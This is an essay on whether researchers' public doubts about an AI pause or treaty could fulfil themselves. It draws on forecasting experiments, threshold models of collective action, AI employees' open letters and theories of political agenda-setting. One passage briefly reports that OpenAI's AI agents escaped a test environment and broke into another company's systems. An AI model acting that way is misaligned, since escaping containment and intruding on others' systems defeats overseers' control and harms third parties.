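Palacio-Vera divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam are hermits. When nearly everyone is a tracker, expectations fulfil themselves, and a fully trusted forecaster can make a correct public forecast even if no correct private forecast was possible.

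Governments in a stag hunt are trackers, because each wants to hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will. Their situation resembles the tipping-point example. Governments whose leaders do not fear the technology are neither trackers nor hermits, since they will race whatever they expect others to do. Some campaigners may be hermits, who in Palacio-Vera's model contribute when the common good seems to be in danger and otherwise leave the work to others. They would work harder after hearing that a treaty was failing, so a pessimistic forecast could discourage diplomats but bring more people to a protest.

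Even if there is a tipping point between governments, a researcher may not be able to push them over it. Her statement has to reach a journalist or adviser, then an official, and then influence a negotiating position. A journalist may ignore her, and an adviser will weigh her view against those of intelligence agencies and companies. The official may already have believed what she said, or may care more about the next election. Even an official she persuades has to win over other departments before the country's position changes.

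In another invented example, the adviser, the official and the negotiators each start with the same confidence in a treaty, and each moves halfway towards the figure they hear from the person before them. The negotiators therefore move an eighth of the way towards the researcher's figure. The treaty has a 60% chance if the negotiators' confidence is at least 30%, and a 5% chance if it is lower.

| Negotiators' initial confidence | Researcher announces | Their confidence afterwards | Chance of a treaty |
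|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 45% | 60%, unchanged |
| 31% | 10% | 28.4% | falls from 60% to 5% |
| 10% | 100% | 21.3% | 5%, unchanged |

In two of these three cases, her announcement makes no difference, however extreme it is. In the other, a shift of less than three points in the negotiators' confidence all but destroys the treaty. If real negotiations work like this, most public doubts about a treaty are harmless but a few do great damage, and it would be very hard to tell beforehand which ones would. Real tipping points are surely less sharp, and many researchers speaking at once would have more influence than one.

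News coverage can also exaggerate a forecast. A headline might turn "unlikely without better inspections" into "impossible", and an official who reads only the headline may become more pessimistic than the researcher intended.

A forecast's influence is easiest to see when few steps separate the forecast from its effect. On the night of the 2018 American congressional elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes report in *Projecting Confidence* (2020) that the odds on a betting market then moved above 50% for the Republicans and yields on American government bonds briefly rose by two to four basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Traders had money at stake and could act within minutes. Diplomats act more slowly and have no single number to react to, so a forecast's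 effect on them is harder to see.

### What experiments have measured

Westwood and colleagues also ran two experiments to test whether forecasts change how people vote. In one, 4,151 Americans read about an invented Senate race between a candidate who shared their views and one who did not. Some saw their candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw the equivalent chance of winning, and others saw both. An expected vote share of 55% corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. People who saw the 55% figure expected their candidate to get 56.5% of the vote on average, while people who saw the 87% figure expected 64.6%, a landslide. Those shown probabilities were also about 7% more certain who would win. But roughly 93% said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw.

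People can say they will vote without giving anything up, so the other experiment charged them to vote. The researchers gave 1,171 people $15 each and assigned them to teams for five rounds. Voting cost $1 and raised the team's chance of winning. Each player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it did not. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw an expected vote share and a probability of victory, both of which were chosen at random. A probability 20 points away from even odds lowered voting by 3.4% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 5.1%), and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9% (3.6% to 10.2%). The vote share had no detectable effect.

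This is the best experimental evidence here that a forecast can discourage people from making an effort. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on whether a player's own team was ahead or behind. If it carries over to politics, a confident prediction that a treaty will succeed could also make its supporters less likely to act. But the players were risking a dollar in an online game, which is closer to a volunteer deciding whether to give up an evening than to a president deciding whether to trust China.

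Nate Silver, who founded FiveThirtyEight, said that the paper should not have been published. His main complaint was that people shown probabilities were underconfident, not overconfident. The paper does show this, although the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote in *so what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) that he could not see where. People told that their candidate had an 87% chance of winning put the chance at 69.9% on average, yet they still overestimated the margin. Silver was right about the underconfidence, but it does not explain the drop in voting in the game, where players had money at stake and most recalled the probabilities correctly.

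Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen also found that people form more extreme beliefs about the result when a forecast gives probabilities rather than vote margins. They found no significant effect on intentions to vote, even after pooling four studies with 854 people (p = 0.13). Gelman considered their data too noisy to rule out an effect and said he did not know whether forecasts could swing an election.

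Experiments on real elections have given conflicting results. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed people polls that made a race look close or not close. The polls changed people's beliefs about the race but not whether they voted, and a much larger trial during the 2014 elections for governor also found little relationship. The researchers caution that the strength of this evidence depends on assumptions about how far their polls changed people's beliefs. In *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) found that such messages did raise turnout. They argue that some earlier experiments confused the effect of a close race with the effect of how the message urged people to vote. The largest difference comes from French overseas territories, which used to vote after exit polls from the mainland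 had come out. This lowered turnout there by 12 percentage points, according to a study that Westwood and colleagues cite. Those voters knew almost for certain who had won, whereas nobody can be that certain about the outcome of a treaty still under negotiation.

*Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies* describes an experiment closer to the AI dispute. Researchers told a diverse sample of Americans either how much public support each of three policies had or how likely it was to pass. Hearing that a policy had little public support made people less favourable to it, but hearing how likely it was to pass had no effect on their attitudes. This suggests that hearing a treaty will probably fail should not make voters like it less, though hearing that other voters dislike it might. The experiment doesn't show whether voters would still campaign for a policy they expected to fail.

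Nobody can estimate f for an AI treaty from past cases, because there have been no such treaties. A paper by Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood, which Gelman's blog discussed in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), argues that even American presidential elections, held every four years, provide too little data to judge how good forecasters are. Campaigners are therefore guessing when they say that doubters halved the chance of a treaty, and so are doubters when they say they had no effect.

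## Private agreement, public silence and open letters

Researchers who call a pause hopeless are relying partly on an estimate of how many people want one, which they base largely on what people say. If many supporters keep quiet, even a careful forecaster will underestimate a pause's chances, and the forecast will give those supporters another reason to stay quiet.

The economist Timur Kuran studied this kind of mistake under dictatorships. He uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting in public what one wants or believes because of social pressure. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) uses the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised both the people who took part and the governments that fell. People who detested communist rule hid their feelings, which made the governments look invincible and misled other opponents about whether an uprising could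 succeed. Because so many people were hiding their views, public opposition could grow very quickly once enough of them lost their fear.

In an interview with Mounk in the magazine Persuasion, Kuran recalled that Lenin told an audience a few weeks before the February Revolution of 1917 that he would never see the great revolution. Lenin wanted a revolution more than almost anyone, so his doubt was presumably sincere. He was wrong, and his pessimism did the revolution no visible harm. Kuran also said that people who falsify their preferences dislike doing so because they lose something by it. They may therefore stop quickly once it seems safe.

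This theory is easy to abuse. Anyone can claim after a surprising change that the support was there all along, and a campaigner can count every silent person as a supporter before any change has happened. The comparison with Eastern Europe is also imperfect, because people there risked prison for speaking out, while an AI researcher who asks for a pause risks much less.

AI researchers still face pressure to stay quiet. In 2024, current and former employees of two AI companies complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to outsiders, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. A former OpenAI employee quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* remembered an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers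 and blog posts for unflattering implications.

Rules like these mostly lead people to stay silent rather than say false things. But silence can also mislead a group by creating what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which most members hold a view and wrongly believe that most of the others do not.

Privately telling people that most of their colleagues agree with them may not end public silence. Suppose an anonymous poll finds that 70 of a company's 100 researchers want to slow down, and each researcher receives the result in a private email. Each of the 70 now knows that most of her colleagues agree with her, but she doesn't know whether the others read the email, so she may still expect to stand alone if she speaks up. Announcing the result at a meeting that everyone attends makes it common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it,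 and so on. In his 2001 book *Rational Ritual*, Michael Chwe argued that public ceremonies, and even Super Bowl advertisements, help people coordinate because everyone watching knows that the others are watching too.

An open letter can also show people where their colleagues stand. In 2026, during a dispute over military uses of AI, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter accusing the government of trying to divide the companies. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

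### When one signature matters

Even people who know that their colleagues agree may wait for someone else to go first. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person joins in. At that point, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. His main example was a riot, but the model also applies to signing an open letter.

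Suppose 100 researchers each have a threshold, the number of other people who must sign an open letter before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one researcher at each number. The researcher with threshold 0 signs first, then the one with threshold 1, then the one with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have signed. But if the researcher with threshold 1 hears a respected colleague call the letter hopeless and decides to wait for two signatures, nobody will sign after the first person, and the letter ends up with one signature.

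The two crowds of 100 people hold almost the same opinions. Yet Granovetter imagined that newspapers would describe one as radicals rioting and the other as solid citizens looking on while a "demented troublemaker" broke a window. He warned against inferring what individuals want from what a group does.

The table applies his rule to some other changes in the same group.

| Change to the group | Final number of signatures |
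|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| The person with threshold 1 waits for 2 | 1 |
| The person with threshold 60 waits for 61 | 60 |
| The person with threshold 1 waits for 2, but the person with threshold 99 signs unconditionally | 100 |
| Everyone with a threshold from 1 to 9 waits for 10 | 1 |
| Everyone with a threshold from 1 to 9 waits for 10, but the person with threshold 99 signs unconditionally | 2 |

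A doubter can therefore reduce the number of signatures by 99 or by 40, depending on whom he discourages. One brave signatory can rescue the letter or only raise its signatures from one to two. If everyone is waiting for ten names before signing, ten people who sign together will bring in all the rest, so organisers have good reason to collect signatures privately and publish them all at once.

Granovetter's general rule has the same form as the condition for an accurate public forecast. Let F(x) be the share of people whose thresholds are no higher than x. If a share x has signed, F(x) will have signed by the next round, and signing stops where F(x) = x. For example, suppose the thresholds in a large group follow a bell curve with an average of 25%. If the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, about 4% of the group signs. If it is 13 points, nearly everyone does. Two professions could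 therefore be equally willing on average but differ greatly in how many of their members sign.

Some of this fragility comes from assuming that people apply their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let simulated people make mistakes at an average rate of about 3%. They used groups of 100 whose thresholds had a standard deviation of 12.2, roughly the point where Granovetter's results switch between low and nearly full participation. When people followed their thresholds exactly, only about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation. With mistakes added, participation rose to 100%, because enough people acted by chance before their thresholds were met to bring in the rest. Outcomes in groups of ten remained very unpredictable.

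If real groups behave like the simulated ones, a single doubter matters more in a safety team of ten than in a company of thousands. But the simulated people could reconsider repeatedly and see what everyone else was doing. A real letter may be news for only a week, and employees mostly see what their own colleagues are doing.

### What people think others want

The best evidence that people underestimate agreement comes from climate policy. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed 6,119 Americans and found that 66% to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but respondents guessed on average that only 37% to 43% did. Andre and colleagues (2024) drew on interviews with nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Worldwide, 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, but people thought on average that only 43% of people in their country would.

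These gaps are probably somewhat exaggerated. People can tell an interviewer they would give up income without having to do it, and respondents may have been guessing what others would really do. People who are unsure of a percentage also tend to guess near the middle, so they underestimate large majorities. But this can't fully explain the gaps, because the average guesses were below half.

An equivalent study of AI would measure whether researchers want a slowdown and how many of their colleagues they think want one. A 2023 survey by Grace and others of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences measured only their own preferences. About a third wanted progress over the next five years to be slower than it was then, and slightly more wanted it to be faster. If opinion is still roughly the same, most researchers who are silent about a pause do not privately support one.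 But the survey covered the whole field, and opinion among safety researchers could be very different.

Polls of the public have a similar gap. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 64% of American adults said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for such a ban. The figure does not show whether those adults know they are in the majority. That would be useful to know, because in the American experiment on policy support described earlier, people liked a policy less after hearing that few others backed it.

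### What four letters made public

Without such surveys, open letters are the main public evidence of what people in the field want. The four that have attracted the most attention differ in what they commit signers to.

| Letter | Content | Signatories | What it made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | More than 1,000 at first, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell | Leading researchers would openly ask for a pause, but most company heads would not |
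| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Many leading researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | The people building AI were willing to call it a possible cause of extinction |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Governments should prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely, and strong public support | More than 50,000 people soon after its release | Support for a ban crossed party lines |
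| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | The US government should support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development | 1,134 employees of AI companies at launch | Staff at rival companies wanted the option of slowing down |

The Future of Life Institute organised the first letter, which called on AI companies to "immediately pause for at least 6 months", as quoted in Nautilus. If the companies would not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Elon Musk was the only AI company leader to sign, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. He registered a new AI company, xAI, that same month, which suggests that a signature is not proof of what someone will do.

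Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but proposed no restrictions. It could be signed by a researcher who wants a pause but thinks it impossible, or by an executive who would fight a pause in court. The statement made the danger much harder to dismiss as a fringe worry, but it did not show what the signatories wanted governments to do.

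A letter that demands a policy distinguishes those two people better, but other supporters may not sign it. Someone who wants a long international pause might refuse to sign the March letter because she thinks six months of voluntary restraint would be useless, and her missing name would look like opposition. Neither of the 2023 letters gave a government much evidence that its rival would hold back, and in Grace's model of a race, that matters as much as the danger.

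The Center for AI Safety reported in a newsletter that the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement had over 50,000 signatories, and described its supporters as a bipartisan coalition. They included the Republican strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Democratic presidents. The list was good evidence that politicians of either party could find allies for a ban, but the leaders of the AI companies did not sign, so it showed little about opinion inside those companies.

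### A dozen researchers or fifty

Many people inside the companies had joined to make AI safer, and privately thought that the companies were in a race unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or disempowerment. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, published that same year, Bagiński and Buteau urged them to say so publicly and to support a ban on artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities.

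Their post started a long argument on LessWrong, an online forum popular with safety researchers. Neel Nanda, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, replied that a ban might be nice in theory but that he didn't think it was "remotely politically tractable". He thought a public statement from him would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues and reduce his influence inside the company. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, was already warning the public about AI, and Nanda doubted that a handful of safety researchers would add much. He said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, could be persuaded to ask for everyone, including themselves, to be shut down.

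One advocate of a global halt said policymakers were confused because people at AI companies spoke of risk but never said they would rather everyone stopped. He had heard this confusion from several elected officials. He argued that staff who kept this wish to themselves because they did not expect the world to stop were contributing to a self-fulfilling prophecy, since leaders who looked to the companies for a signal of danger would not find one. He thought even 12 respected people at one company could change what their colleagues thought acceptable to say by saying they wanted a halt, and that this might eventually make it easier for the company's head to say the same.

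In Granovetter's terms, both men could be right. Nanda was asking whether 50 people would stand out among thousands of employees and to a public that had already heard from Hinton. His opponent was thinking mainly of colleagues inside one company, where a dozen respected names might be enough for the people with the next-lowest thresholds to join. Nanda agreed that changing opinion inside the companies was a good aim but preferred to use memos and messages in internal channels. A widely read memo can create common knowledge within one company, but it doesn't help employees of a rival who are waiting to see what others think.

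Another participant, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly, though in hindsight he often could not name a concrete consequence he should have feared. He thought most people in such places watch what everyone else is watching, so a few honest individuals can have a large effect. He cited the change of mood in Washington after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Someone objected that this was a poor example, because a public demonstration of what AI could do had changed people's minds, not a few brave speakers.

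People in the discussion also plainly disagreed. One Anthropic employee wrote that stopping all progress in AI for decades would be a substantial improvement, and that saying such things at work had done him little harm. An OpenAI employee opposed a pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits, though he would gladly support a ban on dangerous superintelligence. These comments don't establish that either man's colleagues secretly support a pause.

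### What the employees' letter reveals

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026. A copy of the signatory list made that day has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did Dario Amodei and Nanda. Nanda said that coordinating a change of pace would be hard and would need preparation, so making sure the option existed was "obviously good" (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

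This does not prove his earlier forecast wrong. In 2025 he was talking about employees who would ask for everyone to be shut down, whereas Pacing the Frontier does not ask any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down if it became necessary.

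The wording helped to attract so many names. thezvi, a blogger who endorsed the letter, thought its drafters had said about as much as they could without losing signatories. A critic at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, complained that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean recent hacking incidents when a signatory meant the end of humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but thought this was the right choice. The ambiguity does limit what the letter can make common knowledge, because everyone can see that 1,134 people accepted the same words but can't tell whether they fear the same thing.

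Their comments confirm that they did not all want the same thing. David Clyde, who trains models at OpenAI, feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google expected that pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan prepared in advance to one improvised in a crisis. He voiced this doubt about feasibility while supporting work that might resolve it.

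Some people may have signed only because it was easy. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. An employee who signs a text that her employer supports risks little, so her signature is weaker evidence that she wants a slowdown. Suppose that half of a company's employees want a slowdown, and that 60% of them would sign a risky letter but only 6% of the others would. About 91% of the signatories would then want a slowdown. If the employer's approval raised that 6% to 40%, the figure would fall to 60%.

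A leader's approval can also put pressure on staff to sign. A count quoted by thezvi, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, suggests that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Amodei's signature may have pushed some of his staff to add theirs, but Anthropic also attracts people who were already worried about AI. About nine in ten employees there did not sign, so any pressure can't have been overwhelming. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous on the public list, and signing anonymously would do little to please an employer. They may have feared some consequence of speaking openly, or they may just have disliked publicity.

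If fear of going first was holding back thousands of employees, signatures should have risen sharply after the launch. The total reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), an increase of 17% in five days. This looks more like a letter that had already reached most of its likely supporters than the start of a cascade. However, The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that organisers had been circulating the letter before publication, so any cascade may have happened privately.

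The timing makes it even harder to tell whether the signers already held these views or had just formed them. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Some employees probably changed their minds that week. Telling them apart from people who had kept quiet for years would have required anonymous polls of the same employees before the incident and after the letter came out.

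Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, hoped the letter would help people coordinate. He wrote in his comment that coordination becomes possible once people in China, in the United States and at the companies all see that the others want to slow down too. The letter went some way towards showing this among American companies but did almost nothing to show it between the two countries, since all but 18 of the launch-day signatories worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. An official in Beijing could learn from it that many American engineers were uneasy, but not that the US government would hold back.

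At least one politician, Representative Gottheimer, backed the letter a week after its launch. He cited the warnings "from the people building" AI systems in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

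## How expert statements widen or narrow the policies that politicians consider

Representative Gottheimer took little risk by backing the employees' letter, because the employees asked only for work on tools that could slow AI down. Calling for a halt would be much riskier for a politician. The usual explanation for this caution, the Overton window, began as a fundraising pitch. In the 1990s, donors asked why they should fund the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, when only politicians can pass laws. According to the center, its senior vice president Joseph Overton answered that politicians can pass only what the public is ready for, so someone has to change the public's mind first.

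Overton ranked policies by how much government control they involve. For schooling, the list runs from compulsory federal schools to no government role, and politicians support only a band in between. According to the Mackinac Center's *Larry Reed and Joe Lehman on the Overton Window and Joe Overton*, he called this band the "window of political possibilities" and made a cardboard mock-up of a brochure with a sliding window. His colleagues named the idea after him when he died in 2003.

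In 2009, the television host Glenn Beck said that politicians move the Overton window. Joseph Lehman, then president of the Mackinac Center, replied that they seldom do, because they mostly react to what the public already accepts (Lehman 2009). In his account, social change comes first, then political change, then new policy. If he is right, a researcher who privately tells a senator that a pause is hopeless does little harm unless the public comes to think so too. The public could be influenced by such a claim even if it were false. The Mackinac Center says that false beliefs can also shift the window, and gives the example of the weapons of mass destruction that people expected to find in Iraq.

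Public opinion may constrain politicians less than Overton thought. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Our current big stupid* discuss a well-known study in which the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to predict which policies the US government adopted. The preferences of average citizens had a weight of 0.03 in their model, compared with 0.76 for economic elites and 0.56 for interest groups. However, all three together explained only 7% of the variation. The study also covers only proposals that pollsters thought worth asking about, while Overton's claim is mainly about ideas that never get that far.

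A worse problem is that nobody can measure where the window is until a politician tests it. Lehman writes that politicians who back a policy outside the window either have the rare ability to move it or face a very tough re-election campaign. Either election result therefore fits the theory, because a win can be taken to show that the window moved and a loss that the policy was outside it. Lehman also says that letting workers in unionised workplaces refuse to pay the union was unthinkable in Michigan in 1987, and he credits his think tank and its allies with making the idea popular enough to become law. The state repealed the law in 2023. He may be right that the public still supports it, but the theory was invented to attract donors to the think tank and needs better evidence than the think tank's own account of its success.

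### Having a proposal ready

The political scientist John Kingdon gave a more detailed account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He found that a policy has its best chance when officials recognise a problem, specialists have a workable proposal, and the political mood favours action, all at the same time. These openings may be brief. Kingdon's theory is not much better than Overton's at predicting when they will come, but it explains why a proposal that nobody can pass this year may still be worth writing.

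A crisis can quickly widen the range of policies that governments consider. In The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window*, Lehman gives the example of Covid-19, when governments closed businesses and banned gatherings that they would have left alone a few weeks earlier. *Our current big stupid* argues that if 40% of people came to fear losing control of AI, governments could regulate AI chip production as strictly as they regulate uranium enrichment, but that hardly anyone was working out how. One commenter said that much of the work on AI governance stayed within the current Overton window.

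Doubt about whether a treaty is feasible could therefore do harm even if no voter or senator hears it. If it leads the few people who could draft a treaty to work on something else, there will be no draft when a political opportunity comes. Another commenter recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of a halt, thought as recently as early 2023 that anyone working on AI policy was hopelessly naive. He soon changed his mind, and by the time of the discussion dozens of people worried about safety were working on policy. His earlier view may have delayed the field's preparation by some years, though few politicians would have read the results before ChatGPT.

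### Taking cues from experts

Few voters will ever study how to inspect a data centre. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that people form most of their political opinions from what politicians, journalists and experts tell them. People who follow politics closely hear more of these messages but are also better at rejecting those that conflict with their loyalties. The best-informed voters are therefore the most likely to agree with party leaders when both parties agree, and the most divided when the parties split.

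If this applies to AI, safety researchers will influence the public most before the parties take opposite sides on a pause. After that, Republicans and Democrats can follow their party and ignore the researchers.

In a 2015 study, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Participants' estimates of scientific agreement rose by about 13 percentage points. The researchers called the belief that scientists agree a "gateway belief" because they argued that it makes people more worried about climate change, which leads them to support action. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, objected that their model relied on correlations between these beliefs, and that people who saw the message did not support action significantly more than people who didn't.

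A much larger experiment gave Kahan's objection some support. Bojana Većkalov and colleagues (2024) tested the same kind of message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. The message corrected their estimates of scientific agreement by about half a standard deviation, but strengthened their beliefs about climate change by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. It had no direct effect on their support for public action.

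Disagreement may be more powerful. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014) found in a survey experiment that even modest dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental policy. A few prominent doubters might therefore matter even if most safety researchers favoured a treaty. But climate scientists who disagree about the danger give people a reason to think action is unnecessary, whereas a researcher who says that AI could kill everyone and that governments won't agree to stop it does not. In the experiment on policy support described earlier, people did not like a policy any less after hearing that it was unlikely to pass.

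### Making a proposal respectable

Experts can also help a politician who is already worried but afraid of looking foolish. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes such a politician in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). At a dinner with an elected official, Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official told them that a much bigger worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

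The guests had misjudged what the official was ready to hear, and if Soares hadn't been there, they might have kept talking about Iran. This is a single anecdote from an advocate who says he can't share all the details. He also reports that several members of Congress privately praised his forthcoming book but that none would endorse it publicly. By then, Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies had been warning about extinction for two years. Their warnings may have helped these politicians take the danger seriously, but had not made them willing to endorse a book that called for a halt.

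### Whether an extreme demand helps a moderate one

Campaigners sometimes argue that asking for a pause makes milder rules look reasonable. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. A radical group could also have the opposite effect by discrediting the whole movement.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, varied radical tactics and radical demands independently. In their first experiment, 1,116 Americans read about one animal rights group and then another. The first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all human use of animals for food. It either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic, poured blood on delivery trucks and in some cases advocated violence. The second group was moderate, and everyone read the same description of it. The other experiment used the same design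 with climate groups and 1,656 people. In that experiment, the first group wanted either to phase fossil fuels out of cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within a year.

| Change in the first group | Support for that animal rights group (out of 7) | Support for the moderate animal rights group (out of 7) | Support for the moderate climate group (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
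| From moderate to radical tactics | 3.94 → 2.99 | 5.01 → 5.25 | 69.3 → 73.2 |
| From moderate to radical demands | 4.46 → 2.53 | 5.1 → 5.1 | 71.0 → 71.5 |

The moderate groups' figures in the bottom row are simple averages of the published results for peaceful and radical tactics.

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate groups slightly, by about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment. Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderate groups, but they lowered support for the group making them by nearly two points out of seven. An AI pause is a radical demand, as the nuclear freeze was in the 1980s, and campaigners have mostly pursued both through letters and lawful protests. On this evidence, someone who asks for a pause can expect to lose support without increasing support for those who ask for less.

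Simpson and colleagues warn that their design probably favoured the positive effect, because people read about the moderate group straight after the radical one. With more time between the two, people might have carried their dislike of the radical group over to the moderate one.

Research on policies is more encouraging for campaigners than research on groups. In *Centrist by Comparison*, Simonovits (2017) ran six survey experiments and found that extreme proposals made mainstream policies on the same side look more centrist, which increased support for those policies. According to Reason's *How Political Extremism Sways Presidential Elections and Public Policy*, he defined extreme positions as those far from what mainstream politicians stand for at the time. A proposal to halt AI would have met that definition in 2023. His experiments are closer to legislators' decisions than the research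 on groups is, because legislators vote on bills, but his subjects were members of the public, who didn't face pressure from lobbyists or donors.

Other studies of protest have had mixed results. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, found that a radical group increased support for moderates in an experiment on a British university's catering (485 people). In another experiment, on American opposition to fracking (455 people), the only effect was lower support for the radicals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies*, a preprint, reports that extreme tactics did not benefit a moderate climate group and reduced support for policies such as a carbon tax.

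Real protests can affect audiences differently. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When newspapers had recently written more about Last Generation, a group known for blocking roads, articles became more favourable to the moderate group Fridays for Future. So did comments on left-leaning sites, but comments on right-leaning sites became less favourable. None of these patterns lasted over longer periods. The study can't prove that the coverage caused the changes. If it did, an AI campaign that needs Republican votes would have reason to worry about a similar reaction from right-leaning readers, although Simpson and colleagues found no difference between Republicans and Democrats.

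The contrast could also work against a pause. *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, another online post, suggests that someone can make an existing proposal look radical by inventing a more moderate one. A safety researcher who recommends annual reports as the sensible option might unintentionally make a pause look radical. The idea is plausible but untested.

This may tempt campaigners to demand more than they want. In Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window*, Matthew Yglesias accepts that people should argue for good ideas that are currently unpopular, but objects to supporting unsound ideas for tactical reasons. His objection doesn't apply to researchers who call for a pause because they sincerely want one.

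### Giving opponents something to quote

In 2025, an interviewer asked Vice President J.D. Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and asked whether Americans would end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if America paused and China did not.

When a safety researcher says publicly that China would never keep to a treaty, Vance's advisers can quote the statement, and it sounds more credible coming from someone who would like a treaty. The political scientist Adam Berinsky found a similar effect in experiments on the rumour that President Obama's health reform would create "death panels". Corrections worked best when they came from a Republican, who would be expected to attack the reform.

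But Vance already had the objection in mind, and a detailed proposal for inspecting Chinese data centres would have helped him more than the researcher's silence. Even people who wanted a pause disagreed about what his answer meant. Some of Soares's friends thought it showed that Vance was determined to race, while Soares was encouraged that Vance was thinking about the real problem. If people who agree about the danger can't tell from a politician's own words whether the range of policies being considered has changed, they will find it even harder to tell whether an expert changed it.

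### Asking for a pause or for something smaller

Soares thinks that safety advocates ask for too little and hide their real reasons. His main example is SB 1047, a California bill on the most expensive AI models, which the legislature passed in 2024 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. While his friends were drafting it, he advised them to be much more explicit about extinction. After the veto, one of them concluded that his advice had been wrong, because a slightly milder bill might have become law.

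Soares drew the opposite conclusion. Senator Ted Cruz had said that regulation would set America behind China, and Vance had said that it would protect the big technology companies from new competitors. Soares took these remarks as evidence that politicians saw the bill as ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry, and he could hardly blame them. He argued that someone who believed everyone was about to die would not ask for annual safety reports, and that people notice the mismatch. This description is a little unfair, since the bill would also have required developers to follow safety plans and be able to shut down their models, but these were still small demands for people who feared extinction.

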